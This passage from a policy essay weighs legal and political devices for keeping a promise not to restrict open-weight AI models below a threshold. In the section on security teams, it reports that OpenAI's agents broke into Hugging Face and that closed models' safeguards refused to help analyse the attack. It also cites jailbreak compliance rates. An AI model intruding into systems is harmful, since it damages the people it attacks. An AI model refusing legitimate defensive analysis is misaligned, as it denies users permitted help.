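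The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, who cannot answer for how other officials use it unless he can dismiss them. In 1935 the Court had let Congress protect FTC commissioners because it considered their work mostly legislative and judicial. The new majority overruled that decision. It said the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. An agency that set and enforced a threshold for AI models would do much the same, so a president could probably dismiss its leaders at any time.

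According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices thought presidents could now remove the leaders of agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without cause. The commission licenses a dangerous technology and is probably the closest existing model for an AI safety agency.

On the same day, five justices sided with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove, so central bankers kept their protection. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts cited the Founders' belief that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference". Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) describes the protection as narrow and based on a historical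 tradition of independence in monetary policy. An AI board would have no such tradition to support a claim to the same protection.

Congress could still control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. Suppose an AI board had five members, no more than three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to lower the threshold. The president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party. If the president dismissed the other two members, the remaining three could not lower the threshold.

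This works only if the law requires four votes, rather than four fifths of the members in office. That requirement also creates a safety risk, because a board with two empty seats could not lower the threshold, even with proof of danger, until the Senate confirmed new members. The Congressional Research Service warns that rules like these may prevent an agency from acting quickly, or from acting at all.

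Congress could also still interfere with the board. *Hyperdepoliticization* (Rubin 2012) observed that Congress can amend an independent agency's statute, cut its budget and question its leaders in hearings as easily as it can with any other agency. Rubin was writing when American law still allowed Congress to shield agencies from the president, so even that stronger independence didn't protect them from Congress.

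### An ordinary statute

A threshold written into a statute binds the president and every agency. Advocates have more influence over statutes than over most of the other devices, because they can draft bills and find sponsors, as they did with SB 1047. But lawmakers can change a statute the same way they passed it.

Congress might try to prevent this through entrenchment, which means making a rule harder for later lawmakers to change than an ordinary law. Suppose a law passed in 2027 sets a threshold and forbids lowering it before 2037. If Congress passes a law in 2029 that lowers it anyway, American courts would almost certainly apply the later law. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) quotes the traditional principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". The usual justification is that people who vote in 2028 should have as much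 power over the law as people who voted in 2026.

Posner and Vermeule think courts should abandon the principle. They argue that legislatures already bind their successors when they borrow money, sell public land or sign long contracts, so they should also be able to bind them by statute, as long as no other constitutional rule forbids it. Defenders of the principle answer that a debt makes some later choices expensive but doesn't take away a legislature's power to make them. *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) is one of the published replies. The dispute remains academic for developers because the Supreme Court treats the principle as an axiom, as Posner and Vermeule acknowledge.

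*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) describes how entrenchment makes law more predictable, so people can rely on it, but frustrates later majorities. A threshold that nobody could lower until 2037 would suit a developer planning an open model, but it would also stop a majority from responding to new evidence of danger.

Congress can make a law harder to change without claiming to bind anyone. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, mentions rules that require hearings, limit when members may introduce a bill, or demand a supermajority at some stage. Even opponents of entrenchment would accept some of these. A chamber could, for example, refuse to consider a lower AI threshold until a committee had published the evidence and held a hearing. But each chamber can change its own rules, as the Senate did in 2013 and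 2017 when it let a simple majority end debate on nominations.

Lawmakers can also entrench a policy indirectly. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, show that politicians protect their policies by passing laws that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. If Congress paid universities and public hospitals to build systems on open models, those institutions would have a reason to oppose later restrictions. No court would strike down the grants for binding a future Congress, even though they might be harder to undo than a clause that openly tried to bind one. Levinson and Sachs find it hard to justify forbidding formal entrenchment while tolerating this kind.

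### An international agreement

An agreement among governments could add a deterrent that domestic law lacks. If the United States had promised other countries not to restrict models below a shared threshold, they might retaliate if it broke that promise. An agreement could also reduce the temptation to widen a national ban that people were evading, because every member would test models at the same level before release.

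No such agreement protects open release today. Governments are still changing their own policies, and few would promise to allow the spread of a technology they might later consider a weapon. Trade agreements usually let members make exceptions for national security, which is the reason governments would probably give for restricting open models.

Safety advocates can lobby for an international agreement that would make the promise binding, but only governments can make one. The closest existing agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, whose control lists exempt software in the public domain. However, each member decides what to restrict, and the United States was already a member when it removed its own exemption for published encryption software in December 1996. Even a treaty might not constrain a determined president, since presidents have withdrawn from several treaties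 without asking Congress.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

A promise is easier to keep if breaking it means losing something. In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a bargain of this kind in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The leading American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

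The proposal responds to American companies' voluntary and irregular releases of open models, which other businesses can't plan around. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. Chinese models also tend to come with fewer legal conditions. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese releases used one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American releases. The Manhattan Institute admits that it may be hard to find models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

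AI companies have a reason to bargain. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss jointly limiting the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such limits as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and that existing laws offer only partial protection. Amodei wants to cooperate on more than theft and distillation, so the two sides would have to agree on what the protection covered. Still, Anthropic could offer to publish models in return, which would be stronger evidence to developers than another statement that it opposes a ban.

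Either side might withdraw once it had what it wanted. Suppose the protection began in January 2028 and the first release was due a year later. A company could spend that year building shared defences against distillation, then give up the protection and publish nothing. If the release came first, the government could repeal the protection once the weights were public, and the company could not take them back.

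The government has ended antitrust protection before. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, in December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew federal guidelines that had described "safety zones" for cooperation between competitors. Agencies had issued those guidelines and could withdraw them without Congress. Protection in a statute would last longer, but a later Congress could still repeal it.

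Dividing the bargain into smaller steps would reduce the temptation to withdraw. If each release earned a company another six months of protection, neither side could gain much more than six months' advantage by leaving. The law would also have to keep protecting past cooperation after the bargain ended, or companies would be afraid to cooperate.

A company that would rather not publish its models might also be happy for them to fail the evaluations. If it kept its protection after a failure, it would benefit without releasing anything, but if it lost the protection, evaluators would be under pressure to pass dangerous models. A possible compromise is to require the company to publish an older or weaker model whenever its first choice fails.

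Even if the bargain worked perfectly, it would mainly lead companies that now keep their models closed to release open ones. A university or start-up that wanted to publish its own model would gain no right to do so.

### A contract with compensation

The government can also keep its freedom to change the rules and agree to pay for any losses that result. The leading American case is *United States v. Winstar*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1996. In the early 1980s many savings banks were failing. To avoid paying out on all of their federally insured deposits, regulators encouraged healthier institutions to take them over. A buyer took on debts larger than the assets it received. In return, regulators agreed that it could count the difference, called "supervisory goodwill", towards its legally required capital.

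In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this practice, which left some buyers with too little capital. Regulators seized two of the three institutions whose lawsuits reached the Supreme Court. Seven of the nine justices decided that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress had been free to change the capital rules, and the new rules stayed in force, but the government had accepted the financial risk of such a change in the contracts.

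Unlike entrenchment, a contract like this would let a later Congress immediately restrict an open model that turned out to be dangerous, while making it expensive to restrict one for a weak reason.

A developer would need a contract, though, not just a friendly statement from an official. It would have to give something in return, as the savings banks did when they took on debts that the government would otherwise have had to cover. An open-model developer could offer early access for government testers or several years of security updates for public hospitals. The official who signed would also need legal authority. Federal officials generally cannot promise open-ended payments without permission from Congress, so Congress would probably have to authorise these contracts first.

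The contract would also have to state clearly that the government bears the risk of a change in the rules, because American courts are reluctant to infer that a government has limited its own power to regulate. A clause might promise payment if officials block the release of a model below a named threshold, unless they publish specified evidence of danger. Without that exception, officials might hesitate to block a dangerous model because the government would have to pay, but the exception could also lead the two sides to argue about the evidence in court.

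They should also agree on the amount in advance. A company that gives its model away would struggle to prove how much profit it had lost, and the lawsuits after *Winstar* took longer than most AI start-ups could wait. Glendale Federal, one of the three institutions, won about $381 million, but the appeal court did not confirm the award until 2004, 15 years after the law changed.

Even a fairly small payment could make a difference. The developer in the worked example spends 10 and can expect 9.1 back. If the government promised to refund about 1.7 of the 10 whenever it changed the threshold within five years, the developer would break even. A larger refund would make the investment attractive and might persuade some officials to keep the threshold unchanged.

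The contract would protect only the developer that signed it. Advocates can't sign for the government, but they could support a law offering the same contract to every developer, including universities and small companies without lobbyists.

### Businesses that depend on open models

Once enough businesses rely on open models, restricting them becomes politically difficult even if no law forbids it. This is partly why encryption stayed unrestricted. On 22 July 2026 the Little Tech Association, a trade group, wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department on behalf of 179 start-ups. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, the start-ups said they needed access to foreign open models to survive commercially, because they depended on cheaper alternatives to the leading closed models. The larger industry letter followed two days later.

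The number of such businesses is probably growing quickly. By April 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, was sending more than 45 per cent of its weekly traffic to Chinese laboratories, according to the Manhattan Institute. Chinese open models had received only 1.2 per cent in late 2024. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, but any of them that has tested an open model, adapted it and built a product around it would lose time and money if it had to switch.

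Security teams now use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own servers. Microsoft's open letter argues more generally that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. An official who wanted to restrict open models for security reasons would therefore face opposition from some security teams.

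This protection has gaps. Businesses will fight hardest for the model they already use. A hospital might accept a ban on more powerful open models if it could keep its current one. Officials may also act because businesses rely on a model. The US government's testing centre found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The more businesses build on a model like that, the more urgent a restriction may seem. Opposition also grows with every new user, so an official who wants a restriction has a reason to impose it early.

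If thousands of businesses depended on a model, restricting it would be politically harder whether it was safe or dangerous.

Safety advocates can add to this group by using open models in their own research and helping others use them safely, but most of its growth will come from developers and customers who are not thinking about the promise. Companies that sell closed models, such as Anthropic, have a commercial reason not to encourage that growth.

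### Release itself

Publishing a model's weights is the only device on the list that no government can reverse. That permanence worries Amodei, but it is why users who expect later restrictions value open weights.

But having a copy doesn't give anyone a legal right to use it. A government could forbid hospitals and cloud companies to run a published model, order American websites to stop hosting it, or punish people who download it. A release protects access least for people who would use the model responsibly, because they would obey these laws while criminals would still have their copies.

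It also doesn't protect the next model. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres, for example, affects only future Chinese models. A hospital might be content with a two-year-old model that summarises its records, but a company defending its network against new attacks would probably want a newer one.

Because an open release can't be undone, developers who doubt the promise also have a reason to release before they finish testing. Suppose a developer wants to spend three months testing a finished model, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that officials will block open releases in the meantime. It can avoid that risk by publishing today. Officials who expect this have a reason to act sooner, which gives other developers more reason to hurry. Advocates who want careful testing before release should therefore want developers to trust the threshold, even if they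 care little about open models themselves.

A safety advocate that owns AI models could publish the weights of one. The Manhattan Institute observes that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Anthropic, for example, could publish the weights of an old Claude model after a safety evaluation. This would prove little about the company's views on future models, but no later chief executive or board could take the weights back from users.

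### What advocates can promise about themselves

Advocates control what they support, what they oppose and how they spend their money, but not what later governments do. Rubin argues that a group can bind itself only if it has rules that settle who belongs to it, how it makes decisions and how it announces them. Legislatures, companies and charities have such rules, but the safety movement as a whole has none, so each organisation has to make this kind of promise for itself. Anthropic, for example, can't make a promise on behalf of PauseAI or the Center for AI Safety.

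An organisation could publish the conditions under which it would support a lower threshold. For example, it might require that two independent laboratories find that models below the current threshold give novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and that outside experts review the results. Anyone could then check whether the organisation had changed its position, which the phrase "sufficiently capable" does not allow.

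An advocacy group could also name in advance the changes it would oppose. These might include letting an agency lower a compute threshold without Congress, comparing open models only with each other when deciding which are "state of the art", and using export licences to block models below the threshold. For the pledge to be worth much, the group should say what it will do and by when, for example publishing its opposition within a week and telling its lobbyists to work against the change.

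Roessler and colleagues' model shows when such a pledge could matter. In their example, the cautious group refuses to pass a narrow rule because the pragmatists would later help the hawks expand it. They note that a commitment by one party, including a commitment to vote a certain way later, can sometimes make the outcome efficient. If the pragmatists could bind themselves to vote against expansion, the hawks would no longer have a majority for the broad rule, and the cautious group could safely support the narrow one. A similar pledge from the cautious group would change nothing, because it would vote against expansion anyway.

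A promise to oppose wider restrictions adds little if nobody suspects the advocates making it of wanting them. It adds more from an organisation that once asked for a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, because supporters of a lower threshold would expect its help. But advocates don't vote in Congress. Their opposition matters only if officials need their expertise or approval to justify a restriction, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick evidently didn't need Anthropic's in June 2026.

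A legal fund would depend less on officials' goodwill. An organisation could put money into a trust that pays for developers to sue if officials restrict their models without meeting the published conditions. Independent trustees would choose which cases to support, and the organisation could not take the money back. A non-profit law firm represented Novedades y Servicios, the small San Diego shop that challenged the $200 reporting order. A university laboratory or a start-up might need similar help to test in court whether free-speech protection covers model weights.

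Outsiders learn less from a pledge if insincere organisations would make it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers think an organisation has a 50 per cent chance of being sincere. If every sincere organisation and 90 per cent of insincere ones would issue a reassuring statement, reading one should raise the developers' estimate only to about 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of sincere organisations but only 10 per cent of insincere ones would pay into an irrevocable legal fund, seeing the payment should raise the estimate from 50 to about 86 per cent.

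The fund could also directly help the developer in the worked example. If its lawsuits prevented one in eight of the restrictions that unfriendly officials would otherwise impose, the threshold's chance of lasting five years would rise from 45 per cent to just over 50 per cent, which is enough for the developer to break even.

The legal fund could not guarantee that result, because judges might uphold the restrictions or rule too late. An organisation could also abandon its published conditions, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. It could make a reversal more costly by depositing money that it would forfeit to the fund if it supported a lower threshold without the evidence it had said it would require. Independent trustees would need to judge that evidence, but the organisation could set all of this up without asking Congress or the president.
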